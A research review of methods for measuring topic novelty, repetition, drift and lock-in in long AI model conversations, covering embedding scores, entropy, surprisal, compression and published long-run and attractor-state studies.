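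More strangely, the score can fall when an item moves away from all the others. Mironov and Prokhorenkova show this with three points on a circle, where moving one further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. Two of the points are already more than a right angle apart, so their cosine is negative. Text embeddings rarely have negative cosines with each other, so this failure is probably uncommon in transcripts.

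*Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) offers a replacement without this flaw. For two items at straight-line distance *r*, the score is 1 + *r* / √(*r*² + 4*σ*²), which rises from 1 for duplicates towards 2 for distant items. The user has to choose *σ*, which determines how far apart two items must be to count as separate.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 diversity scores on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. Su and colleagues varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, or how different the topics were, and checked whether each score ranked the sets correctly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the Vendi Score averaged 0.77, the mean distance to the nearest neighbour 0.82, and Graph Entropy 0.88. Average pairwise distance did so much worse that they advise against using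 it.

No score responded to only one of the three properties. A falling Vendi Score could therefore mean that a transcript has fewer topics, that one topic has taken over, or that the topics have become more alike. Some rankings also changed with the embedding model, so repeating an analysis with a second model would be sensible. The test used single sentences, and the results may not carry over to turns of several hundred words.

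### How far apart are real topics?

The distance between real turns is typically well above 0 when they share a subject and well below 1 when their subjects are unrelated. Kong and colleagues sorted about 104,000 utterances by topic with a statistical model that uses only word counts, then measured the embedding distances. The average was 0.412 between utterances on the same topic and 0.677 between utterances on different topics.

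If every pair in the example had exactly these distances, the Vendi Scores would be 2.6 for AAAA, 3.1 for ABAB and 3.5 for ABCD, instead of 1, 2 and 4. The transcripts would still rank in the same order, but the score would no longer equal the number of topics, since a transcript that scores 2.6 might have only one.

The distance of 0.412 within a topic helps separate new material from repetition. Two turns about lighthouse lenses can say quite different things, and a model that only rewords itself should produce much smaller distances. The distance to the nearest earlier turn can therefore take three rough levels: high at a new subject, medium while the model is still saying new things about it, and low once the model is repeating itself. The cutoffs depend on the embedding model, so researchers would have to set them using hand-labelled examples.

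A common way to compute error bars is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement and recomputes the score each time. But *One Tool, One Taste?*, a 2026 study that used the Vendi Score to measure the variety of 73 websites, avoids the bootstrap because duplicates in the new samples push the score down. For example, ABCD has a Vendi Score of 4, but a draw such as AABD scores 2.8, and fewer than 10% of draws contain all four subjects, which is the only way to reach 4. Neighbouring turns also depend on each other, so separate runs are probably the best basis for error bars.

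### Reading a self-similarity matrix

The table *K* is useful in itself. Plotted as a grid with a dark cell wherever two turns are similar, it is called a self-similarity matrix. Here are two simplified ones, with # for turns on the same subject and a dot for turns on different subjects:

```
    A A A B B B A A         A B C A B C A B
A   # # # . . . # #     A   # . . # . . # .
A   # # # . . . # #     B   . # . . # . . #
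A   # # # . . . # #     C   . . # . . # . .
B   . . . # # # . .     A   # . . # . . # .
B   . . . # # # . .     B   . # . . # . . #
B   . . . # # # . .     C   . . # . . # . .
A   # # # . . . # #     A   # . . # . . # .
A   # # # . . . # #     B   . # . . # . . #
```

The diagonal from top left to bottom right is always dark because every turn is identical to itself. In the left matrix, each square block on the diagonal is a stretch on one topic, and the blocks at the top right and bottom left show the return to A. In the right matrix, the stripes parallel to the diagonal show a loop, and their spacing shows that it repeats every three turns.

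Drift produces a dark band along the diagonal that fades gradually on both sides, because each turn resembles its neighbours but not much earlier turns. A single turn unlike all the others produces a pale cross.

Each turn's row gives all four scores that compare it with earlier turns. The cell just left of the diagonal is the distance to the previous turn, and the first cell is the distance to the opening. The darkest cell left of the diagonal is the distance to the nearest earlier turn, and the average of all the cells left of the diagonal is the mean distance.

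Turn-taking can also cause stripes, even without a loop. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, averaged the matrices for the first 30 turns of simulated chats with two to eight participants. The matrices had stripes at intervals equal to the number of participants, because each participant had its own role and its turns tended to resemble each other. A two-model conversation could therefore have a stripe at every second turn without repeating a topic. Making a separate matrix for each speaker, or treating each full round as one turn, removes these stripes.

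The cutoff for a dark cell can also mislead. *Chaos in reason* (2026) plots the internal states of language models similarly, but sets the cutoff so that 3% of the cells are always dark. Blocks in the plots from deeper layers often ended where the text changed its focus, so the plots do reflect topics to some extent. But a fixed share gives a text that never repeats itself as many dark cells as one that loops constantly. Researchers comparing transcripts should use the same distance cutoff for all of them.

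### Counting words instead

Word-level measures are older and cheaper, and don't depend on an embedding model. The simplest is cumulative vocabulary, the number of distinct words used so far:

*L*ₜ = |*U*₁ ∪ *U*₂ ∪ … ∪ *U*ₜ|,

where *U*ₜ is the set of words in turn *t*. This can only rise or stay level, because a word that has entered the set never leaves it. If a model repeats "The lamp turns and the light returns" for a thousand turns, its vocabulary stays at six words plus whatever it used before. A rising curve therefore doesn't mean that a model is still exploring, and a transcript can't score lower at the end than at the beginning.

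Kong and colleagues asked how much the vocabulary would grow if the words came in random order. They took each word's frequency *p*(*w*) over the whole run and imagined drawing words independently at those rates. The chance that a word has not appeared after *m* draws is (1 − *p*(*w*))^*m*, so the expected vocabulary is

*E*(*m*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*(*w*))^*m*],

summed over all words in the run. This unigram reference (a unigram is a single word) contains no topics and no conversation, yet it grows almost as fast as the real thing. After 500 rounds, the average transcript had 3,572 distinct words, against 3,382 expected.

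The gap was wider late in the runs. In rounds 801 to 1,000, the models introduced 0.700 new words per 100, twice the expected 0.348. Kong and colleagues conclude that random drawing doesn't fully explain the growth. But much of this gap could come from the reference, which draws words with replacement and so misses some. A word used once in the whole run has a 37% chance of never being drawn. Shuffling the run's actual words would be a fairer comparison, because about 20% of these one-off words would then first appear in the last fifth of the text, compared with only 8% in the reference.

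Another common measure, distinct-*n*, is the number of different *n*-word sequences divided by the total number of *n*-word sequences. "The lamp turns and the light returns" contains six two-word sequences, all different, so its distinct-2 is 1. Written twice in a row, the sentence contains 13, of which 7 are different, and distinct-2 falls to 0.54. Unlike cumulative vocabulary, this ratio can fall, but it tends to fall in any long text because common phrases recur, so it is best calculated over windows with the same number of words.

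Self-BLEU measures overlap between turns. It uses BLEU, a score from machine translation, which checks how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts:

BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^¼.

Here *p*ₖ is the share of *k*-word sequences that have a match, and *b* is a penalty for texts shorter than the references. Self-BLEU compares each turn with all the others and averages the results, so a high value means repetition. For a transcript, using only earlier turns as references makes more sense, for the same reason as with embeddings.

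Self-BLEU would detect the loop about writing prayer, in which only the last noun changed. The sentence "Wait, I'll check if I should mention that I can write prayer" has 12 words and scores (11/12 × 10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9)^¼ ≈ 0.90 when compared with a copy that ends in a different noun.

None of these measures can detect paraphrase. "Rings of glass bend the light into a beam" and "The lens gathers rays by means of concentric prisms" make nearly the same point but share few words. Su and colleagues note that such measures capture only surface variation. A model that keeps rewording one idea could therefore look productive on every measure based on word counts.

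### Do embedding distances match differences in meaning?

Kong and colleagues tested whether their distances correspond to differences a reader would notice. They took all 1,500 ten-round blocks from their main runs, divided the roughly 1.1 million possible pairs into five bands by distance, and drew 40 pairs from each band. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rated each of the 200 pairs for similarity of meaning (1 to 5) and overlap of main topics (1 to 3). Neither model was shown the distances, the source of the texts or the hypothesis.

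Both models tended to rate pairs with greater distance as less similar in meaning. The rank correlation between distance and similarity rating was −0.861 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.717 for Claude Opus 5, where −1 would be a perfect match. For topic overlap, the correlations were −0.751 and −0.731. The two models gave the same similarity rating to 68% of the pairs, and their ratings barely changed when they rated some pairs again in reverse order.

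This is good evidence that the distances track meaning in general, but weaker evidence that they measure novelty within a single transcript. The pairs came from 15 runs by five models, and only about 7% of all possible pairs join two blocks from the same run, so a random sample of 200 would include around 13 such pairs. Telling one model's conversation from another's is probably easier than telling a new turn from a repetitive one on the same subject. Both raters were also language models, so a small check with human readers, using nearby turns from the same transcript, would be valuable.

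### A minimum set of scores

Four scores are enough to give each of the four patterns at least a rough signature:

| Score | Boredom-like switching | Disengagement without switching | Drift | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the previous turn | Small steps, then a jump | Usually small steps | Moderate steps, no jump | Near 0, unless the loop alternates |
| Distance to the nearest earlier turn | Falls, jumps, then settles at a middling level | Usually falls and stays low | Stays middling | Near 0, even if the loop alternates |
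| Distance to the first turn | Jumps at the switch | Roughly level | Rises gradually | Level |
| Self-BLEU against earlier turns | May rise before the switch | Unreliable | Stays low | High if the wording repeats |

The distance to the nearest earlier turn is the most important of these, because it gives a value at every turn and can show whether novelty fell before a switch. The distance to the previous turn helps locate the switch, and the distance to the first turn helps identify drift. Self-BLEU separates loops that repeat the wording from those that repeat only the idea. The Vendi Score is a good addition for comparing whole transcripts, or stretches with the same number of turns.

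Disengagement is the hardest pattern to detect with these scores. A reply like "Truly remarkable" has so little content that its embedding may be far from that of an earlier paragraph on grinding glass, so the reply could count as novel. Researchers should therefore also record the length of each turn.

Nonsense causes the same problem on a larger scale, because random words are unlike anything that came before. In the training experiment by Kong and colleagues, the distance between separate runs rose significantly, but the transcripts had degenerated into repeated nonsense that differed between runs. Someone should read a high-scoring turn before counting it as a new idea.

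## What does entropy over time add?

Embedding scores measure how far a turn is from earlier text, but not how predictable it was, so random words can score as high as a new idea. Entropy measures predictability. A loop is easy to predict, random words are almost impossible, and ordinary writing falls in between. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) treats low-entropy repetition and high-entropy gibberish as opposite failures. But researchers use the word "entropy" for at least four quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

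### Four quantities with one name

Suppose a model writes "heads" or "tails" at random for a while, then recites the days of the week in order, over and over. If each word is one token and the model has become certain of the next day, the four quantities come out like this, in bits:

| Quantity | Formula | Heads or tails | Days of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*) | 1 | 0 |
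| Surprisal | −log₂ *p*(*y*) | 1 | 0 |
| Window entropy | −Σ *f*ᵢ log₂ *f*ᵢ | 1 | 2.8 |
| Step-size entropy | −Σ *q*ⱼ log₂ *q*ⱼ | 1 | 0 |

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to token *v* after all the preceding text, and *y* is the token that came next. The share of the window made up of word or topic *i* is *f*ᵢ, and the share of steps whose length falls into size band *j* is *q*ⱼ. The example assumes that consecutive days are equally far apart in meaning.

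From the first stretch to the second, window entropy rises from 1 to 2.8 bits because the model uses seven words instead of two. Next-token entropy falls from 1 to 0 because each day is fully predictable from the one before. So "entropy rose" and "entropy fell" could both be correct descriptions of the same transcript.

Next-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, while surprisal measures how improbable the drawn token was. If the program samples from the model's own distribution, the two are equal on average. For this reason, *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses surprisal as an easier-to-compute substitute for entropy in long outputs. But the two can differ widely at any single token. If a looping model gives 99% probability to the next token of the loop and 1% to one alternative, the entropy is 0.08 bits.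 If the program draws the alternative, its surprisal is 6.6 bits.

Window entropy needs no access to the model. Fischer and Ram calculate it from the nine topic clusters in their video calls. There it measures how evenly a call covers the clusters, with a maximum of 3.2 bits. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) applies it to tokens to detect repetitive samples, which can otherwise look good because their surprisal is low. Like the Vendi Score, window entropy ignores order.

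Step-size entropy is low when a text moves in steps of similar size. It detects rare switches poorly, because a transcript with 19 small steps and one jump scores only 0.29 bits, close to the 0 bits for a transcript whose steps are all the same size.

### Narrowing without a subject

Yang and colleagues convert next-token entropy into a branching factor, the effective number of options at each step:

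*B* = *e*^*H̄*,

where *H̄* is the average next-token entropy, here in natural-log units. A model that always has four equally likely options has a branching factor of 4. They measured it in Llama models on tasks ranging from exam questions to stories, with 50 samples per prompt. In most cases, it fell as the output grew longer. It was also two to five times lower in aligned models, which have had further training to act as assistants, than in base models. At the start of an output the gap could be as large as 12 to 1.2.

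The decline also appeared when the prompt was random characters, with no subject to exhaust. To find the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the context with the same number of random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. The researchers conclude that a model's own growing output tends to narrow its options, while alignment affects how low and how steep the curve is.

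So neither a fall in entropy nor a rise after new material is enough to show boredom. Entropy can fall when the subject isn't stale, and random tokens can also make it rise.

Longer context alone can lower part of the entropy curve, even when the text doesn't come from a model. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) fed existing texts, including web pages, to language models. As the models received more of a text, more of the next tokens became almost perfectly predictable.

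*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes other conditions, in which entropy per step rises as generated text gets longer and errors accumulate. Instruction tuning counteracts this, and in the largest models it pushes entropy too low. Sampling settings may explain part of the difference between these findings. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, which excludes many of the unlikely tokens that could derail a text.

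*Mirostat* (2020) reports that with some of these settings, long texts fall into a "boredom trap" and become repetitive, while with others they fall into a "confusion trap". The paper's algorithm avoids both by adjusting the sampling to keep surprisal near a target. If an experimenter can remove the repetition by changing how the program draws tokens, the repetition is weak evidence that the model is responding to a stale subject.

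### Surprisal when people change the subject

Research on human conversation shows how much surprisal depends on the context given to the scoring model. Much of it starts from the idea that people convey information at a roughly constant rate. For a word *X*, with *L* as the earlier words in its sentence and *C* as everything before that sentence,

*H*(*X* | *C*, *L*) = *H*(*X* | *L*) − *I*(*X*; *C* | *L*).

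The last term measures how much the earlier conversation helps to predict the word. It should shrink at a topic shift, because earlier talk about lenses gives little help in predicting words about bread. For the left side to stay constant, *H*(*X* | *L*) must shrink as well, so a sentence that opens a new topic should be unusually predictable when scored on its own.

In *Entropy Converges Between Dialogue Participants*, Xu and Reitter (2016) tested this on 1,126 telephone calls and 1,346 other conversations. Their scoring model predicted each word from the two before it, without using earlier sentences. They marked topic boundaries with TextTiling. As expected, surprisal dropped at the start of a topic and then rose.

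However, surprisal started high and then fell for the speaker who introduced the topic, while it started low and rose for the other speaker. *Information density converges in dialogue* (Xu and Reitter, 2018) also reports that the two speakers' levels converge.

The speaker who introduced a topic may have started with high surprisal partly because of how the 2016 study identified that speaker. When a topic boundary fell between turns, the study chose whoever next said more than five words, and longer sentences had higher surprisal per word in both collections. After an adjustment for sentence length, the decline in the introducer's surprisal was no longer significant, but the rise in the other speaker's was.

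In *Shared knowledge in natural conversations*, Maës, Blache and Becerra-Bonache (2022) measured surprisal in 16 free conversations in French, using expert topic labels and a scoring model that also received the preceding conversation. Surprisal fell slightly within a topic. Their estimate works out to a drop of about 9% between the first and the twentieth stretch of speech. The decline came from the speaker who had introduced the topic, while the other speaker's surprisal showed no significant trend.

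Surprisal can therefore drop at a topic shift when each sentence is scored alone, and rise when the scoring model is also given the earlier conversation. The decline within topics is also a problem for any boredom measure based on falling surprisal, because the speaker may have introduced the main facts and now be filling in details.

Surprisal peaks are also unreliable for finding the shifts. Maës and colleagues' most sensitive peak detector located 65% of the labelled topic changes to within five stretches of speech, but only 17% of its detections were near a change. Many of the most surprising words were just rare nouns, including names. A model that mentions an obscure lens maker could produce a peak while still discussing lenses.

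### Did the new subject last?

A surprising turn may start a new subject or be an aside that has no effect on what follows. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, introduced a way to separate the two. They represented each of about 45,000 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament as a mixture of 100 topics, then calculated how surprising one mixture *s* would be to someone who expected another, *r*:

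KL(*s* | *r*) = Σ *s*ᵢ log₂(*s*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ).

For example, if listeners expect equal shares of bread prices and church lands, a speech that is 90% about bread prices and 10% about church lands has a surprise of 0.53 bits.

A speech's novelty is its average surprise relative to a fixed number of preceding speeches. Its transience is the same average relative to the following ones, and its resonance is novelty minus transience. If everyone ignores an interjection and returns to the previous business, its novelty and transience are both high, so its resonance is near zero. An interjection that redirects the debate has high novelty but low transience, and therefore high resonance. On average, Robespierre's speeches were high in both novelty and resonance. The conservative Abbé Maury's speeches had low novelty but influenced later speeches more than their novelty would predict, which Barron and colleagues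 interpret as keeping the debate on track.

Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025), in *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, replaced the topic mixtures with a language model's surprisal. For a turn *x*, with *q*⁻ as the 128 tokens before it and *q*⁺ as the 128 tokens after it,

Novelty(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x* | *q*⁻) / |*x*|

Transience(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*q*⁺ | *x*) / |*q*⁺|,

where the vertical bars give the number of tokens. Both are cross-entropies, meaning the average surprisal of one text when a model predicts it from another. The question "why does bread go stale?" after a passage on lenses has high novelty whatever comes next. If the next turns are about starch, the question helps to predict them and transience is low. If they return to lenses, transience is high.

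The texts came from a museum installation in Denmark, where visitors took turns with GPT-4o to write stories. Over nine days, they produced 27 stories and more than 3,000 exchanges. The team also had two language models write stories in sessions that matched these in number and length. They used a separate model, Mistral 7B, to calculate the surprisal.

Visitors' turns had higher novelty than GPT-4o's. More novel turns had higher resonance, with slopes of 0.973 for people and 0.842 for the model. Fundal and colleagues conclude that surprising content tends to persist, and report that this effect was weaker in the stories written by two models.

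The slopes don't support that conclusion. Resonance includes novelty, so the slope would be 1 if novelty had no relation to what followed. Slopes of 0.973 and 0.842 imply that transience rose by about 0.03 and 0.16 bits for each extra bit of novelty. More surprising turns were, if anything, slightly worse at predicting the text after them. The same arithmetic affects the version by Barron and colleagues, though less strongly, because both of its terms score the same speech and tend to rise together. Anyone applying these measures to a model transcript should report novelty and transience separately.

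The visitors' higher novelty is easier to accept, but one likely source of it is turnover, which a closed transcript doesn't have. A new visitor took over after about four exchanges on average, and most didn't look back through the earlier pages.

### Compression instead of a scoring model

All of these surprisal scores depend on the model that calculates them. The compression program gzip can measure repetition without a language model. It replaces a string that has occurred before with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more.

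*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared how well human and model continuations of the same passages compress. After about 20 sentences, the model texts became increasingly compressible as they grew longer, while the compressibility of the human texts levelled off. Human and model texts of similar length had similar word entropy, so the models must have arranged their words more repetitively, which window entropy can't detect.

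Kong and colleagues used gzip to test whether their three-model conversations became easier to derive from their own past. For each ten-round stretch *W* and the history *H* before it, they calculated

*R* = |*W*| / [*C*(*HW*) − *C*(*H*)],

where *C* is the compressed size and |*W*| the uncompressed size, both in bytes. If a stretch of 1,000 bytes adds 250 bytes to the compressed file, *R* is 4. If it adds only 125, *R* is 8. From the early to the late part of a run, *R* rose by 4.115 on average. The median rise was 2.579, so some runs must have risen much more than others.

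A longer history gives gzip more to copy from, so any text should show some increase. The model's style might also become more uniform over time in every run. Kong and colleagues therefore compressed each stretch after each of three substitute histories: one from another run of the same model, the run's own history with its intervals shuffled, and the run's own history in reverse. They calculated how much the true history saved compared with each substitute.

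The true history's advantage grew from early to late stretches in all three comparisons, by 0.0067 against other runs, 0.0140 against shuffled histories and 0.0144 against reversed ones. The first comparison suggests that late text increasingly repeats material specific to its own run. The other two show that the order of the history also matters. Since gzip can only copy from roughly the last 32,000 bytes, late text probably resembles recent rounds more than distant ones.

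These gains look small, though. If they are in compressed bytes per byte of text, they save at most 1.5 bytes per 100 bytes of text, whereas a rise in *R* from 4 to 8 would save 12.5. Most of the overall rise may therefore have little to do with a run's particular history.

Kong and colleagues also tested whether runs lose rare words over time. They picked the most common and the rarest tokens from the early part of each run and recorded when each one last appeared. In the final ten rounds of a 200-round span, 92% of the common tokens still occurred, but only 17% of the rare ones. They interpret this as erosion of rare vocabulary, but a word that appears once every 100 rounds will be missing from about 90% of ten-round stretches even if its rate never changes. Running the same analysis on shuffled rounds would show how large a gap to expect without any change over time.

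Compression also misses paraphrase, just as Self-BLEU does.

### Which curve would bear on boredom?

Falling entropy has too many possible causes to be informative alone. It can come from the narrowing that Yang and colleagues found with random prompts, from a longer context, from a sampling setting or from lock-in. In the days-of-the-week loop, which the model never leaves, next-token entropy is as low as possible. Entropy can also fall during useful work, because a model that has chosen a method for a calculation has fewer plausible next steps, though it may not have exhausted the subject.

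The most relevant curve shows each turn's surprisal given the earlier transcript, relative to when topics end. One fixed outside model should score every turn with the same amount of context. If staleness drives switching, topics with lower recent surprisal should be more likely to end than others that have lasted equally long. Low transience after a switch would distinguish a new subject that lasted from an isolated burst of nonsense. The analysis should also include embedding distance, because new wording can keep surprisal high when the content is old.

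Next-token probabilities could help to show whether a switch was a sampling accident, but the first token's probability is often misleading. The model can open a new subject in many ways, and each may be unlikely even if a switch is very likely. A better test would be to generate 100 new continuations from just before the switch and count how many change the subject. If only two do, the original switch was probably an accident, whereas 60 would mean the model was already likely to switch. Yang and colleagues used similar resampling to study how exam answers depend on earlier text. Repeating the test throughout a topic would estimate the switching hazard directly, including in transcripts where no switch happened.

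## What happens to topics and novelty in long runs?

In most long runs that researchers have recorded, the text quickly moves away from its opening and then settles into a pattern that depends on the model. Some models end up exchanging thanks, one kept adding events to the same court case, and others work through a research project. None of these studies set out to test for boredom, so it matters what their measurements would have shown if a model had left a subject because the subject had gone stale.

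### A thousand rounds without a topic

Kong and colleagues did the longest runs, using Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each model, they ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds between three copies of it. They told every copy, "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules", and invited it to take any action, alone or with the others. A referee model checked whether each message addressed the other copies and, if it did, each of them wrote a reaction. The 15 runs contain about 104,000 messages, or about seven per round.

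The researchers embedded the text of each ten-round stretch and measured its distance from the first stretch. This distance rose quickly at the start and averaged 0.192 over the second half of the runs, when it grew by only 0.0011 per 100 rounds, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kong and colleagues call the overall pattern semantic collapse. The name is a little misleading for this curve, which starts at 0 (the distance between the first stretch and itself), rises and levels off. A level curve alone doesn't prove that the conversation has stopped changing.

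A topic model, which uses only word counts, gives better evidence of narrowing. It describes each ten-round stretch as a mixture of 20 topics, where a topic is a set of words that tend to occur together. Raising *e* to the entropy of the topic shares, as in the Vendi Score, gives the effective number of topics. For example, a stretch split 84% to 16% between two topics has an effective number of 1.55. On average, this number fell from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65 in the last 100, while the share of the largest topic rose from 71% to 84%. Neighbouring stretches also became more alike. The researchers repeated the analysis with 10 to 50 topics and ten random starting points for each, and found a decline every time.

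The Vendi Score fell much less. Kong and colleagues drew ten random 16-token fragments from the first third of a run and ten from the last third, then divided each set's score by ten. The average fell from 0.716 to 0.696, which is like going from 7.2 distinct fragments out of ten to 7.0.

These two results may be compatible. The topic model describes ten rounds at a time, while the fragments come from more than 300 rounds. If the models stayed longer on each topic late in the run but still visited nearly as many in total, the number of topics in each ten-round stretch would fall a lot and the variety of the fragments would fall only a little. That would be the opposite of growing restlessness. However, 16-token fragments differ for many trivial reasons, so variety could also have fallen more than the Vendi Score shows.

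Kong and colleagues also sorted each model's stretches into clusters by their embeddings. Runs typically stayed in one cluster for a long time. Some never switched, and those that did switched at different points. For Phi-4, typical words were "clarify", "context" and "guidance" in one cluster and "feedback", "engagement" and "implement" in the other. Both sets sound like an assistant helping with a task, although the model had none. The clusters were also close together, with an average distance of 0.162 between their centres, so a switch may not have changed the subject much.

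Vocabulary kept growing, but more and more slowly. The models introduced 4.7 new words per 100 in the first 200 rounds, compared with 0.7 in the last 200. Four models that the team examined for changes in tone also moved from statements towards questions. Late in a run, the models might therefore seem curious to a reader, even though their range of topics had narrowed.

The five models produced distinguishable text in long runs. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on separate runs to recognise which model had written a text. Over the 1,000-round runs, the average probability it gave to the correct model ranged from 0.72 for GPT-4-mini to 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.20 for random guessing.

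The levelling off doesn't seem to require conversation. When a single model continued alone for 200 rounds, its text also moved away from the opening early on and then more slowly. The team tried thirteen kinds of change to settings, prompts, memory, training and other parts of the system, but none reliably made the text broader while keeping it coherent.

The researchers also tried to predict where each model would level off, using only its first 50 rounds. Their average error was 0.060. The late distances of the 15 runs had a standard deviation of only 0.056, so guessing the overall average every time would probably have done about as well.

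### Debates that end in a model's own style

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* covers much shorter conversations about set topics. Pairs of models discussed 20 controversial topics, such as zoos and corporate tax rates, in 20-turn conversations. In the main version, one model supported a position and the other opposed it. In a neutral version, both models just discussed the topic. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, and others were two different models.

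When copies of a model talked to each other, their final turns differed from those of other models in similar ways across topics. The neutral version also produced final turns specific to each model, so the assigned roles were not the only cause. Repeating some of the debates with three random seeds produced similar final turns.

The regions are less distinct than the paper's main score suggests, though. The score is *S* = *D* / *W*, where *W* is the average squared distance of a model's endpoints from their own centre, and *D* is the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model. All eight models score above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, and the paper takes this as evidence that they are separate. But *D* can be written as

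*D* = *c* + *W* + *W*′,

where *c* is the squared distance between the two centres and *W*′ is the spread of the other model's endpoints. Therefore

*S* = 1 + (*c* + *W*′) / *W*,

which can't be below 1. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that.

A silhouette score is more informative. It compares how close each endpoint is to others in its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.066 for endpoints grouped by model in a two-dimensional projection. This is statistically significant but weak, so a model's identity affects where its conversations end, but the areas where different models end up overlap considerably.

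The paper also compares how widely the embeddings were spread across topics at the first and last turns. The spread shrank for three models and grown for five. Gemini Flash ended with 60% of its initial spread, while Claude Opus, which had only ten turns, ended with 2.6 times its initial spread. Six of the models have exactly the same initial value, so the first turn was probably the shared opening message. If so, these ratios compare a model's final text with the experimenters' text, and don't show whether the model became more or less varied.

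The debaters' tone changed more clearly. A judge model rated agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones. The share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%, while the share of content that extended an earlier point rose from 16% to 35%. This could be drift, or the debaters may have disengaged and agreed because it took less effort than finding another objection.

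Claude Haiku often left the subject by talking about the conversation itself. In a debate about banning cell phones, it repeatedly turned from the policy to the structure of the exchange. Other models made more of these comments with Haiku than with copies of themselves, and in one example a partner also started using Haiku's language for ending conversations. The comments may be a way out of a stale discussion, or they may be a habit that has little to do with staleness, since Haiku comments on the conversation more than the other models do in general. Testing this would require checking whether the comments become more common after novelty falls.

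### Do the words or the meanings run out?

The two studies seem to contradict each other, mostly because they measured different things. Kong and colleagues report that vocabulary kept growing while movement in meaning levelled off. In the debates, the entropy of the words in each turn fell and consecutive turns shared more wording, but semantic similarity stayed flat or fell, and the distance from the opening topic kept rising.

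One study counted all the words used so far, and the other looked at each turn separately. Suppose a model's first turn contains 16 different words, each used once, which gives a word entropy of 4 bits. Every later turn contains eight different words, seven old and one new, again each used once. The entropy per turn drops to 3 bits and stays there, while the total vocabulary grows by one word per turn. Both findings could therefore be true of the same transcript. Shorter turns also tend to have lower entropy, so part of the decline in the debates could come from length.

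For meaning, Kong and colleagues compared long passages, whereas the debate study compared single turns. Averaging many messages removes most of the differences between them. If every pair of messages is at cosine distance *d*, the distance between the averages of two separate groups of *m* messages is

*d*ₘ = *d* / (1 + (*m* − 1)(1 − *d*)).

With *d* = 0.5, two groups of ten messages are only 0.09 apart, and two groups of 69 messages (about ten rounds) are 0.014 apart. Kong and colleagues embedded long passages of text instead of averaging single messages, but the effect should be similar.

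Their own results suggest that it is. In a separate analysis of four models, they embedded messages individually and measured each one's distance from the first. The distance was 0.283 for the second message and 0.458 for the 92nd, still well short of the distances in Reddit threads. The figure of 0.192 for whole stretches therefore doesn't mean that individual late messages were nearly the same as early ones.

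The debates are also much shorter than the long runs. Even if both speakers send a message in each of the 20 turns, a debate has only 40 messages. At seven messages per round, Kong and colleagues' models reached that number in about six rounds, before the end of the first ten-round stretch. The rising distance in the debates may be the same movement that appears at the start of the long runs, with the debates ending before it could level off.

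Finally, the opening message of each debate named a subject, so every digression increased the distance from the topic. The free conversations had no assigned subject. Their reference point was ten rounds of the models' own text, which may already have contained the habits the models later settled into.

Part of the debate results is still hard to interpret. The paper measured the overlap between consecutive turns with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. "The lamp turns and the light returns" and "The lamp turns and the keeper returns" share six of their seven words in order, so they score 0.86. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the scores levelled off between 0.67 and 0.85, which is close to copying. The paper takes the flat or falling semantic similarity as a sign of continued diversity, but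 similarity can also stay flat at a high level, which would mean the turns kept repeating similar content. For these models, the overlap in wording is probably the better guide. For Grok and Claude, where it rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2, continued variety is much more plausible.

### Gratitude, silence and a flood docket

In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported a more striking ending in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a published report on the model's testing. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, by which point the copies were using very few different words. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from different starting points and then stay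 in.

One proposed explanation, which the paper credits to the writer Scott Alexander, is that each copy matches the other's positive tone and slightly strengthens it. If every message were 10% warmer than the last, the thirtieth reply would be about 17 times as warm as the opening. This would be drift, because each turn builds on the one before, and it could happen whether or not the philosophical discussion had gone stale.

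Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the same ending in seven models. For each model, they ran five 60-message conversations between two copies. The prompt gave both copies "complete freedom to explore any topic, idea, or direction", and the first message was "Hello!" Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read each finished conversation and assigned it one of six phases. The first phase is initialization and the fourth is the emergence of gratitude. The researchers counted the last two, spiritual or meditative convergence and symbolic compression, as spiritual bliss.

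Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached these two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The ending is therefore not specific to Claude, and not all Claude models reach it. It also depends on how the conversation begins. All three DeepSeek conversations that opened with an arithmetic problem instead of a greeting ended outside these two phases.

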